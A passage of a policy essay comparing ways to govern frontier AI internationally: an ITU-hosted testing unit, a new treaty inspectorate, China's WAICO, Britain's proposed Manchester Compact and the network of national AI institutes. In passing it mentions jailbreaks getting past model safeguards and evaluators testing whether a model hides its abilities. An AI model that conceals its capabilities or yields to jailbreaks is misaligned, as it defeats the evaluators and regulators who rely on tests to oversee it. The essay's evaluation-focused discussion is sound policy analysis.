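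The next session, in New York in May 2027, could matter somewhat more. Its co-chairs are to negotiate "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for both the Panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly can use the same review to decide whether both continue. Governments that wanted a hosted testing unit could propose one in these talks, though the host agency's members would still have to agree to host it.

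### A hosted testing unit

Suppose the ITU's members agreed in 2030 to host an AI testing unit. Their resolution could include a statute, as the WHO's did for IARC, and neither the ITU nor the unit could change that statute alone. Unlike the Panel, the unit would have rules on conflicts of interest, voting and publication from the first day.

Joining would be optional, and states that joined would pay. A modest unit might have 20 participants and a quarter of the UK AI Security Institute's funding, or about 18 million francs a year. Equal shares would be roughly 900,000 francs each, almost three times the price of one ITU contributory unit. Poorer participants could pay less, or contribute staff. The money would go into a separate account, with a reserve large enough to finish current work if a big contributor left. The unit would take nothing from AI companies or from foundations with large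 stakes in them.

A board of 15 could reserve five seats for the participants with the most advanced AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and the other participants would elect the remaining ten members. If the annual programme needed ten votes, the five leading states would need at least one ally to block it, and the elected members could pass it over their objections only if all ten voted for it. The board would appoint the director and choose which dangers to study, but it would not vote on results.

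The unit's scientists would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to ask them to remove secrets, and would then publish their conclusions. They would say whether they had removed anything and whether any conclusion depended on it, as METR did in its report on Anthropic.

The unit would also have its own computer network and vetting, and the ITU's managers would have no right to see its files. It would test models remotely where possible and would probably start with downloadable ones.

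### The unit and the five tests

The unit's legal authority would still be weak. Cancer is a health problem, so few people could object that IARC lay outside the WHO's purposes. But a separate board does not change the host's constitution, so tests for biological weapons would still be outside the ITU's purposes. Governments could choose a host whose mandate fits better, but no existing agency covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control together. Verification would need a treaty whichever agency hosted the unit.

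The unit would improve on the current ITU most in technical competence. A separate budget could pay for permanent specialists, whose posts would not have to compete with the ITU's work on submarine cables or its satellite backlog. National institutes could lend experienced staff. Salaries might remain a problem unless the statute allowed exceptions to UN pay scales.

The unit would also be more independent than an ordinary ITU department. Neither a majority at the Plenipotentiary nor a study group chair from a company whose product was under test could rewrite its results. But the states funding the unit would include those whose companies it tested, and they could gradually weaken it by refusing budget increases, which is harder to notice than censorship. The ITU would have influence too, since its Secretary-General would presumably sign the contracts and decide whether to waive immunity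 if a test went wrong. If the unit repeated the British accident of July 2026, the victims would complain to the ITU, and its other members would want a say in the response.

Voluntary membership helps with access and secrecy because states could accept the unit's vetting rules as a condition of joining. American and Chinese developers would still worry about staff from the other country. The unit could assign staff to tests by nationality, but this would somewhat reduce trust among them. Access to unreleased models would still depend on developers and, for American developers, on export controls.

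The hardest weakness to fix through the unit's statute is that the leading states may not accept the unit. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members, even though the Panel only summarises published research and requires nothing from American companies. Some of the American objections would apply less to the unit, since most UN members would have no vote in it and the United States would have a reserved seat. A US government less hostile to the UN might find that attractive. China voted for the Panel but asked it to concentrate on capacity-building, and supporting that work is a much smaller commitment than offering its own unreleased models for testing. If either country stayed out, the unit could test that country's models only after release.

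## A new institution or a network of national institutes

A testing unit inside the ITU would depend on its constitution and inherit some of the ITU's disputes. Governments that want to avoid both problems could found a new organisation with its own treaty, or leave testing to national AI institutes and link them in a network, as a group of mostly rich countries has done since 2024.

### Why governments rarely start from scratch

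*Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, by Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, describes four options for a government facing a problem. The government can use the institution that normally handles the problem, choose among several existing ones, change an institution's basic rules, or create a new institution. Governments consider these options roughly in that order and stop at the first that seems good enough, even if a later one would work better. Officials can't foresee every consequence of a new arrangement, so they prefer the organisation they know.

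A new virus, for instance, goes straight to the World Health Organization. New institutions are rare and slow to create, and they are most likely to emerge after a breakdown or a major crisis such as the Second World War, which led to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. One of the book's older cases is the Mixed Courts of Egypt, which settled commercial disputes. Merchants were calling for such courts by the middle of the nineteenth century, but they did not open until 1876.

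On this account, governments are likely to take AI standards to the ITU or to ISO and IEC, choosing whichever favours them most. No existing agency suits verification, however. *International institutional choice*, the book's chapter on theory, argues that governments are more likely to accept demanding and risky steps when existing arrangements fit a problem badly. An AI inspectorate would therefore probably be a new body, but governments might not create it until something had gone badly wrong.

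China founded its new AI organisation without a crisis, which fits the theory poorly. Perhaps existing institutions are good enough for most governments but not for a rising power that can afford to build its own.

A larger difficulty for AI is that Jupille and colleagues presume governments have reasons to cooperate, and ask only which institution they will choose. It is far from clear that the United States and China want anyone to check their laboratories. One hopeful point in the book is that governments may bargain less hard when they cannot foresee who will gain from an arrangement. Few people could predict which country a limit on AI training would favour in ten years, though it is easier to guess who would lose from one next year.

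### What makes an international body work

A new body could also turn out badly. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) compared the performance of 53 international organisations, using ratings from five governments' evaluations and a survey of the organisations' staff. Two of them, the World Food Programme and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, both work on food security. Almost every state belongs to both, and each had about 4,000 staff. Yet among 50 bodies that Britain and Australia rated, the World Food Programme ranked eighth and the Food and Agriculture Organization fifth from the bottom.

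Lall mostly blames governments for poor performance. They set up an organisation to pursue a shared goal, and then each is tempted to use it for narrower ends. Organisations do better when they have real freedom from their members, which a well-written statute can't guarantee. That freedom comes partly from alliances with groups other than governments and partly from work so technical that diplomats struggle to direct it. Other scholars fear that officials with too much freedom will serve themselves.

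If Lall is right, the choice between a new AI body and an old one matters less than it seems. An AI evaluator would benefit from the technical complexity of its work, because few ambassadors could dispute a test of whether a model hides its abilities. Alliances would be harder to build, because the most useful allies would be the companies that own the models and the computing power, and the evaluator is supposed to judge them. Universities, national institutes and independent testers such as METR would be safer allies.

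The evidence is only suggestive for AI. Donor governments produced the ratings and may favour organisations that suit them. Much of the work they rated, such as delivering food or vaccines, differs greatly from inspecting a rival's laboratories.

### How long a new treaty takes

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's Statute took effect in July 1957. That was quick, especially during the Cold War, but the new agency could inspect very little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which greatly widened its inspections, took effect only in 1970.

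The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and took effect in April 1997. In between, a preparatory commission in The Hague recruited and trained inspectors, so inspections could begin soon after the treaty took effect.

The nuclear test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and some, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, have not. A preparatory organisation nevertheless runs around 300 facilities that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces, and these detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

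If an international AI institution took as long to found as the IAEA, one that opened in December 2026 would have been started in the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. If a treaty took as long to go from signing to taking effect as the chemical weapons treaty, one that took effect in December 2026 would have been signed in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. No government then had an institute for testing frontier models. Negotiators at that time would have been writing rules for systems much weaker than the agents that institutes now test on simulated networks, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up since.

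A sensible AI treaty would therefore set the inspectors' powers in its text and leave technical limits to a body that could revise them by vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention works somewhat like this. Its members added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists in November 2019 without renegotiating the treaty, though this came 20 months after the poisoning in Salisbury, England, that prompted the change.

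The rule for when a treaty takes effect matters too. If an AI treaty required ratification by both the United States and China, either could hold it up for thirty years, as has happened with the nuclear test ban treaty. If it required neither, governments might pay for an inspectorate with almost nothing to inspect. The IAEA's Statute took a middle course by requiring 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. A similar rule is harder to write for AI, which has only two leading countries. The treaty could let the organisation start with whichever countries are willing and delay the duty to admit inspectors until both the United States and China had joined.

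### Proposals for an inspectorate

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Projects above a threshold of ability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers followed safety standards and restrict the release of models. They did not say who would vote in it or how it would deal with a government that refused to admit its inspectors.

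Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence soon, published a more detailed draft in late 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervised those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep advanced chips in monitored facilities, except for small groups of chips.

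That limit is strict. A company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 per cent of top speed, would reach it in:

10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds

This is about seven hours, so the monitoring would have to be continuous. The plan would stop frontier development, whereas OpenAI proposed supervising it. Any government that thinks it is winning, or that the danger is remote, has an obvious reason to refuse.

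The UN's advisory body was much more cautious in 2024. Besides the fund and the small office that the Biden administration discouraged, it proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a training network, and a common framework for data. It thought governments might need an institution with monitoring and verification powers if the risks became more serious and concentrated. Governments have since created the panel and the dialogue, which cost little and place no binding obligations on them, roughly as the theory of institutional choice would predict.

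The UN process could still produce a treaty. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expects the review of the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could use the review to start work on an international legal instrument on AI. If talks began in January 2028 and moved as fast as the IAEA negotiations, a treaty would take effect in the second half of 2031.

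There are slower precedents, even for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, according to its *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reports that no state had ratified the convention by August 2026. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not give anyone the right to inspect a frontier laboratory.

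### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization". It operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), but UN Secretary-General Guterres still attended the ceremony. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

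Eight more countries soon joined the 29. The list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Iran, but not India, the United States or any EU country. SESEC cites a Chinese centre's estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population, but the share is closer to 40 per cent.

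WAICO will exist in law once three states have ratified the agreement. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first state to ratify (Yicai, 2026), which left two more ratifications needed. The low threshold allows a quick start, but Magliveras warns that an organisation with three working members would defeat its own purpose.

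The agreement creates a secretariat and a council of all the members. The council seeks consensus but can otherwise decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of the membership attends. With 38 members, 26 must attend, and if all 26 vote, 18 can pass a decision. China has no formal veto. Members will pay according to a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, and the council may also accept money from companies and individuals if this does not distort the organisation's purposes.

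WAICO's functions, as Magliveras lists them, include training, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and aligning members' development strategies, rules and technical standards. Its purposes include addressing AI risks, but only in civilian uses. Its listed functions do not include testing frontier models or inspecting data centres. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could still produce binding rules without a further treaty, but this seems optimistic because its members have so far mostly promised to help each other.

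Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, thinks WAICO mostly brings together things China already does with individual countries, such as training. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she doubts that it is mainly a rule-making body and expects standards to spread more through the Chinese models and equipment that members adopt than through documents. In the same collection, Michael Caster of Article 19 treats WAICO as one of several parallel institutions that China is building to make its state-centred approach to technology look normal. Both could be right, because an organisation that trains a country's officials will influence how they regulate even if it never adopts a rule.

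WAICO could help with safety by giving its members a way to press China for better testing of its models. Many members will use those models, and Blablová cites studies in which jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, worked more easily on some leading Chinese models than on comparable Western ones. China may also listen to these members more readily than to Washington. But WAICO depends on its host for momentum, and probably for much of its money, so it would find it hard to publish a damning report on a Chinese laboratory.

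### The Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree on AI safety through the G20, whose members are 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for what Burnham calls the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

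The proposed compact has an advantage over WAICO and the existing network of institutes because the United States and China both belong to the G20. It also needs no ratification. But the G20 has no permanent staff and works by consensus, so either country could block the text or weaken it. The compact is so far closer to a list of aims than to an institution, since the British announcement names no body to do the independent checks and no penalty for a developer that refuses them.

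The first guardrail also has a technical problem. Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Nobody yet has a test that would show whether governments had kept a promise to keep AI under human control. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which may include more detail on what developers would have to demonstrate.

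Burnham also has to change the group's direction. Under the American presidency, the G20 agreed on a document with a confusingly similar name, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will put an international agreement before dedicated AI legislation at home. This makes some sense because a single country's rules may drive developers elsewhere, but Britain would have a stronger case in Manchester if its own law already required what it was asking of others.

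Burnham's smaller offer, to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries, may be his most practical, because Britain can do it without waiting for the G20.

### The network of national institutes

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its experts first met in San Francisco that November, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its founding statement, the network listed research and testing among its four priorities and promised to help countries at every stage of development benefit from AI.

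The members have run joint tests to find out whether they could get comparable results. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They looked at its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when it was supposed to rely on a given text. The main lesson was that small differences in how testers set up the same test could change the score.

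Singapore and Japan led a second exercise, which tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. Testers translated thousands of requests covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Testers also used another AI model to mark the answers and found that people still needed to check its judgements. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Scores again depended partly on choices such as how many attempts an agent got.

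This work is useful, and the ITU could draw on it for its product benchmarks, but it involved models that were already public. Agreeing on how to mark an answer in Telugu is much easier than letting a foreign institute see an unreleased model or a working method of attack.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American standards agency NIST also renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a focus on innovation and adoption. The network's new name probably makes it easier for the current US government to stay, and most of its work was always measurement. But if the network measures abilities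 without saying which results are worrying, others will have to make that judgement, which is the hardest part.

### What a small club gains and loses

China is not a member of the network, although it signed the declaration at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Since 2025 it has had a loose counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in which CAICT takes part. The usual reason for excluding China is that the best tests of what AI models know about hacking or weapons are themselves sensitive. American and Chinese officials would be equally hesitant to share them with a rival.

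| | Network of institutes | WAICO | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine countries and the EU | 38 founding states | The G20, if all agree |
| Legal basis | Agreement between institutes | Treaty that needs three ratifications | Political commitment |
| United States | Yes | No | Yes, if it agrees |
| China | No | Yes | Yes, if it agrees |
| Tests frontier models | Members do | Not among its functions | Would rely on independent experts |

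A small network of national institutes can work in ways that a UN agency can't. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States already exchange secret intelligence, so they have vetted staff and secure systems. The American and British institutes have agreements or close working relationships with the main American developers. If a method fails, a few specialists can change it in a week, without waiting for a study group or translation into six languages. A company that distrusts one member can deal with another instead.

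The network's drawback is that it leaves out most of the world. Counting every EU country, it covers 35 states and about one person in seven. Kenya is the only country that belongs to both the network and WAICO. The governments of Nigeria and Bangladesh can't ask the network to test a model or see the evidence behind a test, even though users there depend on the same models as users in London.

This also makes the club's findings less credible where they matter most. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance and security. The US commerce secretary used the release to declare that American AI dominates. The measurements may well have been accurate, but a Chinese official had an easy excuse to ignore them. Western readers would treat a CAICT report on OpenAI in much the same way.

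Adding members would make the network more legitimate but reduce its access, because each new government increases the risk of a leak, or at least the developers' fear of one. The network could reduce this problem by letting any country join the work on languages and methods while only a smaller group shared sensitive results. Countries outside that group would resent the arrangement, though perhaps less than being left out entirely.

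### Duplication, delay and old rivalries

A common objection to a new organisation is that many bodies already work on AI governance, and another secretariat would compete with them for the same few experts and donors. More than 40 types of AI governance instrument exist, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), which draws on the UN panel's report. The objection is convincing for standards, training and scientific assessment. It applies to WAICO, because the ITU already offers members training and a place to write standards. It is weak against an inspectorate, which would duplicate nothing because nobody currently verifies limits on AI training.

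Delay is a better objection to a new institution, because a treaty that takes effect in 2031 will do nothing about the models of 2027. But an existing agency would face the same delay, since it would also need a treaty to carry out inspections. Governments could also set up a preparatory body immediately, as they did for the chemical weapons and test ban treaties, to train staff and try out monitoring devices at volunteers' data centres. The test ban's monitoring network shows how much such a body can achieve without a treaty in force, but its sensors detect explosions from a great distance, and nothing equivalent exists for training runs.

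The hardest objection to answer is that a new institution would have the same rival members. If the United States rejects global governance of AI and China wants governments in charge, a new treaty won't make them agree. Supporters can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union founded the IAEA together during their nuclear arms race. But both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to start with the two leading states themselves, which would be much harder to negotiate.

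A new body could at least avoid some of the disputes that an existing agency would bring with it. Its founders could reserve seats for the leading states, decide in advance whether inspectors may name a culprit, and exclude arguments about domain names and telephone tariffs. These choices would improve an agreement that the two governments already wanted, but they are unlikely to persuade either government to seek one.

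### Dividing the work

Governments can use different arrangements for different purposes. Chatham House supports a plan from the UN's July meeting in Geneva to link small coalitions through the UN without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested aiming for a minimum by 2027: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests that work in many languages. Chatham House concedes that this could not bind the United States or China. But it would let a developer in a smaller country show several regulators that it had met their rules without paying to repeat each test.

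In a workable division of labour, the national institutes might test unreleased models and keep dangerous details to themselves. Once a method was safe to publish, they would pass it to the ITU or to ISO and IEC, which could turn it into a standard and train people to use it. A new treaty body would handle verification if the leading states ever accepted meaningful limits.

Most of the trouble would come in passing on findings. If the British institute found that a new model could break into hospital systems, Kenya might learn of it through the network of institutes, while Tanzania, which is not a member, would have to wait for a public notice. The institute would need a rule, agreed in advance, on when to warn non-members and how much to tell them. Otherwise British officials would decide, and they might worry about embarrassing a developer or an ally.

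Turning a method into a standard has risks. A method of testing for a dangerous ability could become obsolete while it went through the ITU's slow approval route. The institutes would also have to explain their methods to study groups where Chinese companies do much of the work, and they might prefer to publish on their own. Neither problem is serious for ordinary matters such as language coverage, record-keeping and the format of incident reports, and governments could begin with those next year.

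The division could also become an excuse for inaction. As long as the club tests models and the UN holds meetings, governments can say that somebody is dealing with AI safety, and the existing arrangements may seem good enough until an accident shows that they aren't. If Jupille and colleagues are right that new institutions usually follow crises, some government should pay for a draft treaty and a small preparatory staff beforehand. Otherwise, negotiators will have to write a treaty from scratch, in a hurry, after a disaster.
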